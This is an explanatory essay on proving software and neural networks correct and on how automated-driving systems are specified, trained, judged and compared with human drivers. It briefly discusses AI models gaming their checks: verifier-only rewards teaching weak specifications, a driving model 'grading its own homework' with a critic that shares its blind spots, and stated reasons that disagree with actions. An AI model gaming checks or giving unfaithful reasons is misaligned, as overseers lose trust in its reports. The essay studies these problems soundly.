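Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will bring formal proof into ordinary software development. The main obstacle so far has been the labor required. The seL4 operating-system kernel had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines for each line of code. If models can write such proofs, their tendency to make things up matters little, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof. Kleppmann expects the challenge to shift to writing the specification, but considers this far easier than writing a proof by hand.

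De Moura makes a similar case and reports an early success in which Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data, for every compression level and any file under a gigabyte. This is a strong guarantee against corrupted data, but the theorem alone doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that each just copied their input would meet an equivalent specification.

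*The Specification Spectrum* is more sceptical. It argues that a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer than the program and much harder to write. The verified part also has to work with databases, caches and outside libraries that nobody has verified.

Both sides accept that writing the specification becomes the hard part, and the difficulty depends on the task. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. This suits sorting and compression, where such programs exist and people agree on what they should do. In other cases, the specification is hardly simpler than the program. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33, so a reviewer who reads only the specification saves little effort.

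De Moura also argues that proving exposes wrong assumptions, because some step of the proof fails. That happens when the assumption conflicts with the specification. But a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year may put that rule into both the specification and the program, and the checker will then accept the faulty function. A person reading the specification may spot the mistake, but only if they know the rule for century years.

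Measurements of how well models write specifications vary with the method. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave four models 400 small tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model wrote a specification and then a program to meet it. Verifiers accepted 71.0% of the programs, but only 44.1% of the attempts also covered every requirement on a list people had written in advance. The coverage check used fixed matching rules and a logic solver, so these figures do not depend on a learned judge.

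Claude Sonnet 5 achieved the best result, with extra steps for listing requirements and repairing code. It succeeded on 65.5% of the tasks overall, including 85% in Python but only 31% in C, where a specification also has to describe how the program uses memory.

More complete specifications were sometimes harder to satisfy. When Qian and colleagues had the model Kimi-K2.7-Code list the requirements before writing specifications in Rust, average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. Training that rewarded a model only for passing the verifier could therefore teach it to write weak specifications.

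Yang and colleagues' lowest scores should be interpreted more cautiously. They asked a model to prove in Rocq that each specification accepted known correct answers, and checked that the specification did not accept wrong ones. Only 28.0% of the specifications by the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed. However, just 30.5% of specifications written by human experts passed the correct-answer part of the test, so the prover's weakness accounts for much of the low score. Many of the models' specifications also failed because they contained invalid Rocq, an error that a compiler reports immediately.

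Current models can often write an adequate specification for a small, well-described function, and they do so about half the time for repairs to real projects. An incomplete specification raises no error message, so someone has to find it by comparing it with the program's purpose. This takes the same kind of judgement as reviewing the program itself.

### Bounding what a network can output

Proof can also apply directly to a learned model. A trained neural network is a fixed function, so a statement about all its outputs over some region of inputs is either true or false.

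The classic case is a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, which give the distance and direction of another aircraft, its heading relative to the unmanned aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score.

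One required property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards it. If $R$ is the region of inputs that fit this description, and $f_j$ is the score for advice $j$, the property is

$$\text{for every } x \in R: \quad f_{\text{clear}}(x) > \min_j f_j(x)$$

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove this for most of the 45 networks. They also found inputs on which some networks violated other properties.

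A much smaller network shows how such a proof works. It has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, two internal units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x - 0.5), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose $y$ must never exceed 0.6. The quickest method tracks the range of each unit separately. Since $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5, $y$ is at most $1 - 0 = 1$. That bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the highest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$, and no single input produces both.

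The tool can then split the region at 0.5. Below that point $h_2$ is 0, so $y = x$, which is at most 0.5. Above it, $y = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, so two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

Each unit in this kind of network is either off, with an output of 0, or on. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there are up to $2^{300}$ on/off combinations, far too many to check one by one. Practical tools use quick bounds to rule out most combinations and split the region only where the bounds are too loose.

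Researchers compare these tools each year on common problems and hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which again compared the tools on speed and the size of problem they could handle.

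Size remains the main difficulty. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that methods for checking whether small input changes alter a network's answer are limited either in how many units the network can have or in how many of its inputs can vary. Tools have improved since, and some can now check certain properties of image classifiers with millions of weights. But those properties usually concern tiny changes to one picture, whereas the ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters.

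### Why "detects every pedestrian" has no formula

The usual question about an image classifier is whether its label stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{if } |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

A proof of robustness shows that faint noise cannot change the network's answer for the picture $x$, but not that the answer is right. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original picture, the proof guarantees that it also misses the pedestrian in every picture that differs only by faint noise.

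Specifying that a network detects every pedestrian is harder. ACAS Xu's inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write "close and directly ahead" as a few inequalities. A high-definition colour picture consists of about six million brightness values, and the precondition would have to be a formula over those values that is true exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian. It would have to cover a child half hidden behind a stopped van but not a photograph of a child printed on the van's side. Anyone who could write such a formula could use it as the detector, but nobody knows how, which is why developers use machine learning for this task.

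In practice, a collection of labelled pictures takes the place of the specification. Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification". Like a test suite, the collection doesn't define the correct answer for cases outside it. People also disagree about how to label some pictures, such as when a distant shape might be a person or a post, so no classifier can match everyone's labels.

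### Perception contracts

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by proving a property of the whole vehicle. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes an approach that Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois developed. They separate the perception system, which turns camera images into estimates such as the distance from the lane's centre, from the controller, which decides how to steer. Then they ask how large the estimation error can be before the controller becomes unsafe. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit.

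A *perception contract* states the bound on the error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for it. The contract must allow everything the real perception system does, at least in part of the range of surroundings. The vehicle must also remain within a chosen set of safe states when the analysis replaces the perception system with any behaviour the contract allows.

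Suppose a car is safe while its centre stays within 0.9 metres of the middle of the lane. Its controller receives a new estimate of the car's offset from the middle ten times a second, and steers back whenever the estimate is 0.5 metres or more. Between estimates, the car can move sideways by at most 0.1 metres. Under the contract, the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres.

If the true offset is 0.7 metres or more, the estimate is at least 0.5, so the controller steers back. If the offset is below 0.7, it can grow by at most 0.1 before the next estimate, so it stays below 0.8. A car that starts within 0.8 metres of the middle therefore stays within that distance. If the error can be as large as 0.4 metres, the argument fails, because the controller might not react until the offset reached 0.9, and the car could drift to almost 1.0 metre.

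This proof does not involve pixels, so it would hold for any perception system that stayed within the bound, whatever network it used. Mitra's group has used the approach for lane keeping and automated landing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes the landing work.

The bound still has to come from data. According to Quanta Magazine, Mitra says the guarantee that a particular network meets this bound is statistical. In Sun, Yang and Mitra's *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), a learned component takes each estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A small drone landed safely on its pad when its controller used these sets, but a controller without them failed at the same task.

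High probability may not be enough over many hours of driving. If an estimate breaks the bound once in 10,000 times, a car that makes ten estimates a second will break it about every 17 minutes. One bad estimate may do no harm, but the proof does not cover what happens after it. The measured rate also applies only to conditions like those in the data, and fog or low sun may increase the errors. Some designs add a monitor that checks for such conditions during operation.

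A limit on numerical error also suits some tasks better than others. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing told Quanta Magazine that landing involves lining the aircraft up with the runway and making sure the runway is clear. The simulated improvement he reported was in alignment, where an error is a distance or an angle. A numerical limit is less suited to checking that the runway is clear, where an error can be a failure to see a vehicle.

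A contract for obstacles could require the system to report every person within 40 metres and locate each one to within half a metre. A proof about braking could use this as a premise, but it restates the pedestrian requirement in terms of the street instead of pixels, and only labelled scenes can provide evidence that the network meets it.

Someone also has to choose the set of safe states. A requirement that the car stay in its lane is easy to write as an inequality, but it would keep the car behind a stopped delivery van indefinitely. To let the car pass, engineers have to specify when leaving the lane is acceptable, using either a formal driving rule or examples.

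## How driving systems are taught what is acceptable

Developers who want a car to leave its lane at the right moments can write rules for it, train it on recordings of human drivers, or train it on people's judgments of driving. Some newer models also write out a reason before they act. All these methods require a standard, which the law describes mainly as what a good human driver would do.

### The careful and competent driver

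Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The law already holds human drivers to this standard, according to the government's page *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. A British motorist who falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver commits careless driving, and courts decide case by case what that standard requires.

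The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026, in a consultation titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). The ten principles include obeying traffic law, behaving predictably and responding safely to the emergency services. None of them defines a careful and competent driver. When the government asked for views in 2025, people listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking, but no clear definition emerged. The 2026 consultation ran until 9 September. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expected the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027.

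The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few automated vehicles to produce statistically significant figures soon, and collisions can be counted only after a vehicle is on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering treating a driver as careful and competent if they drive well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

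The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The central principle of the January draft, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, was that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The British government expected the rules to take effect in early 2027. The rules contain few strict pass/fail tests. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence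 that the system is safe enough.

The term "unreasonable risk" comes from the car industry's standards. ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults, defines it as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. The definition therefore still depends on what people accept.

Neither standard is the same as obeying traffic law. A car can obey every rule and still drive badly, for example by stopping on a clear road for a plastic bag. The UN regulation has a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a May 2026 proposal to revise the guidance on what that means. A competent driver also breaks rules in some situations, since swerving across a solid line may be the only way to avoid a child. The British Act treats safety and legality as separate tests, and the legality test requires only an "acceptably low risk" of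 committing a traffic infraction.

### A formula for a safe distance

Some of this standard can be written as mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the duty of care, the principle in civil law that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It formalises five rules:

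- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, do so.

For the first rule, they calculate how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

$$d = \max\left(0,\;\; v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

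Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking the rear car has to allow for. The rear car keeps accelerating at up to $a$ during its response time, then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, the least braking the model requires of it. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

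Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². Then

$$d = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

The rear car needs a gap of about 40 metres, or two seconds' travel. If the gap becomes too short, the car has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal verification of these distances for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars heading towards each other.

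The proof works for any values of the parameters, but the distance depends heavily on them:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| No change | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Assuming that the vehicle ahead may brake very hard makes the guarantee hold more often, but also makes the car so cautious that it holds up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the values. Choosing them means deciding which mistakes by other drivers a careful driver must allow for, which cannot be determined mathematically.

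RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. If the car has not detected a cyclist, it has no distance to put into the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. They say that with their method of combining the sensors, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a rate of one fatality per billion hours. That is far less than a billion hours of test driving, but it depends on the systems failing independently, which they would not do in heavy rain that degrades both at once.

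### Ranking rules that conflict

A car sometimes cannot obey all its rules, so the rulebooks mentioned earlier rank them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as they used it at nuTonomy, a developer of automated cars. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible outcome breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit might return the number of seconds the car spends above the limit. If the car has to speed to avoid something worse, it will then speed as briefly as it can.

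In a fully ranked rulebook, the planning software compares two outcomes on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Suppose a car is too close to an obstacle to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. The car crosses if "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line".

Censi and colleagues also tested a case in which every option ended in a collision. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down before the impact. When a change in the order of two rules ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. This impact was harder, but the car's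 maker would not be to blame for it.

Strict ranking can also give absurd results, because the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. If clearance from parked cars ranks above comfort, the car will brake violently to gain one more centimetre. In Censi and colleagues' method, engineers can avoid this by giving two rules equal rank and adding their violations together, using weights that someone has to choose.

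NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as "do not scare farm animals". The only priority they treated as settled was that human safety comes first. They considered all other priorities open for discussion and argued that the public and regulators, not engineers, should decide those that concern safety and liability.

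One ranking may not be enough even for a single city. In the benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026), the ranking depends on the situation. An ambulance on duty, for example, may rank progress above obeying road markings and drive against the traffic. The car must therefore also recognise which situation it is in, which a ranking cannot help it do.

### Copying human drivers

Developers can use imitation learning instead of writing rules. They record people driving and train a model to produce the path the driver took next. The model can learn habits that nobody thought to write down, such as how far to edge forward at a junction before the view opens up.

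A model trained to imitate human drivers also picks up their bad habits. If most drivers on a road exceed the limit by 5 mph, a model that matches them closely will do the same. Under the draft British principles, any human driving data that developers rely on should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". A developer could delete every recorded violation, but that would also remove the excusable ones, such as crossing a line to get round a stopped van. To keep those and delete the rest, the developer first has to determine which violations are excusable.

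Models that imitate good drivers also have few examples of getting out of trouble to learn from, because good drivers rarely get into it. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in every thousand wrong on roads like those in its training data. In a minute it makes 600 decisions and should get 0.6 wrong on average. But a small mistake may put the car somewhere the recorded drivers never were, such as half a metre too close to the kerb. If the model then gets every later decision wrong as well, the average rises to about 149. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that an imitator's total number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of decisions.

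Developers can add artificial examples of recovery. In 2018 Mayank Bansal and colleagues at Waymo reported that plain imitation was not good enough for complex driving, even with 30 million examples. They shifted some of the recorded cars off course so that the model had to learn to return, and they penalised collisions and driving off the road. These penalties go beyond imitation because they train the model to avoid specific outcomes. Like Gold's learner, a model trained only on valid examples has little basis for working out where valid driving ends.

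Waymo now depends less on recordings of human driving. The company says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it used to rely heavily on high-quality manual driving, but that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A system that learns from its own driving needs a way to tell good driving from bad.

### Scoring possible paths

People can supply these verdicts by rating driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset for testing end-to-end models, which plan a path directly from camera images. It contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. To find such situations, Waymo's software first selected about 0.1% of 6.4 million miles of driving, and people then narrowed the selection to about 0.03% of the total.

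For each rated situation, a person marks the moment when the car has to make a decision. A model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Trained raters then choose three, at least one of which must be good driving. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults. A path they regard as safe and feasible must score at least 6.

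Read literally, the scheme deducts no more points for one dangerous act than for one illegal act, and a path with a single safety fault still scores 8. Experienced raters may correct for this in practice, but the written scheme provides for this only when the path has other faults too.

A new model's path will seldom match a rated one exactly, so Xu and colleagues give it credit for being close. They compare positions after 3 and 5 seconds. If $s$ is the score of a rated path and $m$ is the distance from it divided by the permitted tolerance, the model receives

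$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}$$

They calculate $m$ separately for forward and sideways distance and use the larger value. At each time, the model gets the highest of its scores against the three rated paths. Its final score is the average over the two times, or 4 if the average is lower. For a car that starts at 40 km/h or more, the sideways tolerance is 1 metre after 3 seconds and 1.8 metres after 5. Suppose the model's path is within tolerance of a 10-point path at 3 seconds, but 2.7 metres to one side of it at 5 seconds. It gets 10 for the first and 3.2 for the second, an average of 6.6.

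This score measures how close a path is to driving that raters approved, but a nearby path is not always safe. A path 90 centimetres to the side of a perfect one can get full marks even if a cyclist is riding in that gap. A path that no rater considered scores 4, whether it is harmless or leads into oncoming traffic.

The ratings still capture something that comparison with human recordings misses, because there is often more than one good way to drive and a recording contains only one. Across 19 submitted models, closeness to the recorded path was only mildly related to the rater-based score. One model, WayNet, was among the best at matching the recorded path, but its rater-based score was well below those of most other models.

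Ratings can also be used to train models. Two of the submitted models, Poutine and AutoVLA, improved with reinforcement learning, but Poutine gained much more. Its reward was the rater-based score, while AutoVLA's was closeness to the recorded path. Poutine scored 7.99 out of 10, the highest of the models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. It may have led partly because it was trained on the same measure used to rank the models. In the test, which is open-loop, the model proposes a path but never drives it, so the test cannot show whether the model would recover from its own mistakes.

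### Waymo's learned Critic

Human raters can review a few thousand situations, but not the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week, so the company uses a learned model called the Critic to judge that driving. According to Waymo, the Critic searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Other software then generates better alternatives, which become training examples for the Driver, the model that controls the car. Waymo tests the improved Driver in simulation, and the Critic checks that the fault is gone. The Critic also helps provide the rewards and penalties used to train the Driver in simulation.

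Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the Critic covers safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Neither post gives the Critic's rate of false accepts or false rejects, or describes a test of it against human verdicts.

Those figures would be valuable because the Driver and the Critic both come from Waymo's Foundation Model, so they may share blind spots, as OpenAI's code generator and reviewer may. If the Foundation Model does not distinguish a police traffic break from an ordinary queue, the Driver may edge round the patrol cars and the Critic may not flag the error. Checking the repair with the Critic would not help, because the Critic would apply the same mistaken standard.

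The Critic has advantages over the Driver because it examines logs after the event. It does not have to decide in a fraction of a second, and the logs can include what happened next. Waymo also uses complaints and other feedback from riders and local communities, which can reveal faults that the Critic missed.

Waymo also describes an independent validation layer in the car that tests every proposed path against limits from physics and traffic law, and calls it a "hard backstop". But Waymo's cars cross double yellow lines to pass stopped vehicles, so the layer must allow some breaches of traffic law. The company does not explain how it decides which ones. Unlike RSS, which is a list of fixed rules, the layer is partly learned.

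### Driving models that state their reasons

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Waymo uses one, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire and the lane beside it is clear, the rest of the system may detect room to pass, while the vision-language model can suggest another route. Waymo says that such models are too slow to control a car in real time and have too little spatial awareness on their own, so a faster system drives the car and uses their output as hints.

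Research models go further and write out their reasoning before they produce a path. Three of the models that Xu and colleagues describe do this:

| Model | Writes reasoning first | Rater-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

The best model reasons first, but so does one of the two weakest. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also finds that results on this dataset vary more among models that use language than among those that go directly from images to actions. The models also differ in training data and methods, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

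The score also does not test whether the written reason matches the path. A model that wrote "slow down for the pedestrian" but produced a path that speeds up would lose points only for the path. In 2025, Nvidia's researchers measured this agreement in their Alpamayo-R1 model and reported that rewarding it during reinforcement learning improved it by 37%. This is the developer's own figure, and it implies that reasons and actions often disagreed before that training.

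Agreement between a model's stated reason and its planned path is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model that has learned to slow down near crossings, and has separately learned to mention pedestrians near crossings, will give a reason that matches its path even if it has not detected the pedestrian. A better test would change the written reason and check whether the path changes too, or remove the pedestrian from the scene and check whether both the reason and the path change.

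### Four approaches to the delivery van

RSS can calculate how much empty road a car needs to pass the van. For two cars heading towards each other, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. Suppose each travels at 10 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. The passing car, which is in the wrong lane, must be ready to brake at 4 m/s², and the oncoming car at only 2 m/s². The safe distance is then about 56 metres. If the pass takes six seconds, the cars close another 120 metres, so the passing car needs about 176 metres of clear road. If a bend hides everything beyond 100 metres, it should not pass. A formula suits that part of the decision well, but it doesn't cover whether to break a traffic rule or wait for the van's driver to return.

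A rulebook can settle that case, and the result depends on how its rules are ranked. Censi and colleagues tested two rankings on a car approaching a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planner crossed the lane boundary to leave enough space. When the order was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed with less space. It never waited, because both rulebooks ranked being blocked as the worst outcome. If an engineer instead ranks not crossing a solid line above not being blocked, the car will wait behind a stopped van for as long as the van stays. Adding a higher-ranked rule against waiting more than 30 seconds would bring the car closer to how a human drives, but the engineer would have to justify the 30 seconds.

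A model trained by imitation copies what the recorded drivers did, but they may have responded differently to the same situation. Suppose half of them waited behind a stopped van and half moved 3 metres to the side to pass it. A model that minimises its average squared error will plan to move 1.5 metres, which could take it into the corner of the van. Models that propose several distinct paths avoid this problem, but they still have to choose one. The recordings also leave out why each driver passed. One may have passed because they saw the van's driver carry a parcel to a door. A model that learned only to go round stopped vehicles might overtake a queue at a red light.

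Raters can tell a stopped van from a queue of traffic, but their scores may still teach a model to wait behind the van. Under Waymo's scoring scheme, a rater in California could take 2 points off a path that crosses double yellow lines and 1 point off a path that waits too long. The paths would then score 8 and 9, and a model trained on those scores would learn to wait. In Britain, the same crossing might be lawful and score 10. Raters also cannot see a wait of several minutes, which is when passing becomes most reasonable, because the recordings last 20 seconds and the paths 5 seconds. A critic that processes whole journeys can detect such a wait, but how long it allows the car to wait and which lines it allows the car to cross depend on the standard its developer trained into it.

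A model that writes reasons could state that the van's driver is unloading, and a person could check this against the recording. Waiting behind the van is also one of the few situations in which a slow model has enough time, because the car is standing still while it decides. Once the car has pulled out, it may have a second or two to give up the pass if a vehicle is oncoming, so the faster system, which gives no reasons, has to make that decision.

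## What road records show about automated driving

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Over those miles, they crashed much less often than human drivers do. But schools and police have recorded the cars repeatedly breaking the same traffic law without hitting anyone.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a death. If its true rate is $r$ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is

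$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $rn$ is about 3. So if a fleet drives $3/r$ miles without a death, we can exclude a death rate of $r$ or higher with 95% confidence.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It found that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it beats that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet could show that it beats the human injury rate with only about 4 million injury-free miles.

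This rule agrees with the earlier result that $n$ hours without failure give only an even chance of another $n$ hours without failure. The rule excludes failure rates above $3/n$, but at many of the remaining rates a failure in the next $n$ miles is still likely.

If the fleet has one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate near 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would require a fleet to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.

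Waymo's cars have driven close to 275 million miles, but that doesn't show that they have a lower death rate than human drivers. The company's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcycles, freeways and country roads. The comparison also assumes that the same system drove every mile.

### What a software change does to the evidence

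Waymo regularly replaces the software in its cars. One release, dated 20 August 2025, introduced a fault that made them drive past stopped school buses, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator of vehicle safety. The cars had already driven more than 100 million miles by then, but those miles could not have revealed the fault because they were driven on earlier software.

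If each release counted as a new system, none would accumulate the 275 million miles needed. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, so one release would have taken more than two and a half years to reach that total, but the faulty release was in wide use for about two months.

Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, since most of a system usually stays the same. But it is hard to know in advance what a change will affect. The August release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, and an existing feature that keeps the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles then malfunctioned.

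Waymo argues that its safety record has not worsened while it unified its service area around San Francisco and expanded into more complex settings, including airports. This is reasonable evidence that its process for approving new software does not usually raise the crash rate. It is much weaker evidence about any single release, or about behaviour that rarely leads to a crash.

### Waymo's crash rate and the human rate

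The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison of automated vehicles and human drivers in July 2026. Its study, *Rise of the machines*, led by Eric Teoh, covers San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Operators of automated vehicles must report even trivial contact to the regulator, while figures for human drivers come from police reports. To account for this difference, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and estimated which were serious enough for a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, according to Collision Repair Mag.

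Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and concentrates on injuries. In the table, rates are crashes per million miles:

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | about 50 million | Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
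| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes in each row (64, 183, 80 and 3). They account for chance variation in those counts but treat the human rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of their comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* (2025) reports that version's main results as 85% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Peer review makes an error in the method less likely, but Waymo still chose and ran the analysis, so the IIHS result provides an independent check that more miles analyzed by Waymo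 could not.

The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the four-city average rate.

### Disputes about the comparison

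Deciding which crashes deserve a police report takes judgement, and practice may differ between places. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that these differences may explain the weaker result in San Francisco. They probably cannot explain the overall result. Even if the IIHS researchers had missed half of the driverless Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would be 2.56 per million miles, still 37% below the human rate.

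Injury comparisons have a similar problem, because many injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an official estimate that 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city.

Some streets are also more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its cars drive most. It can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison could favor either Waymo or human drivers, depending on when Waymo's cars drive.

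Which human drivers a car is compared with matters more for judging whether its driving is acceptable. Both comparisons include all drivers, even those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite official figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. A car can therefore be safer than the average driver without meeting British law's standard of a careful and competent driver. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

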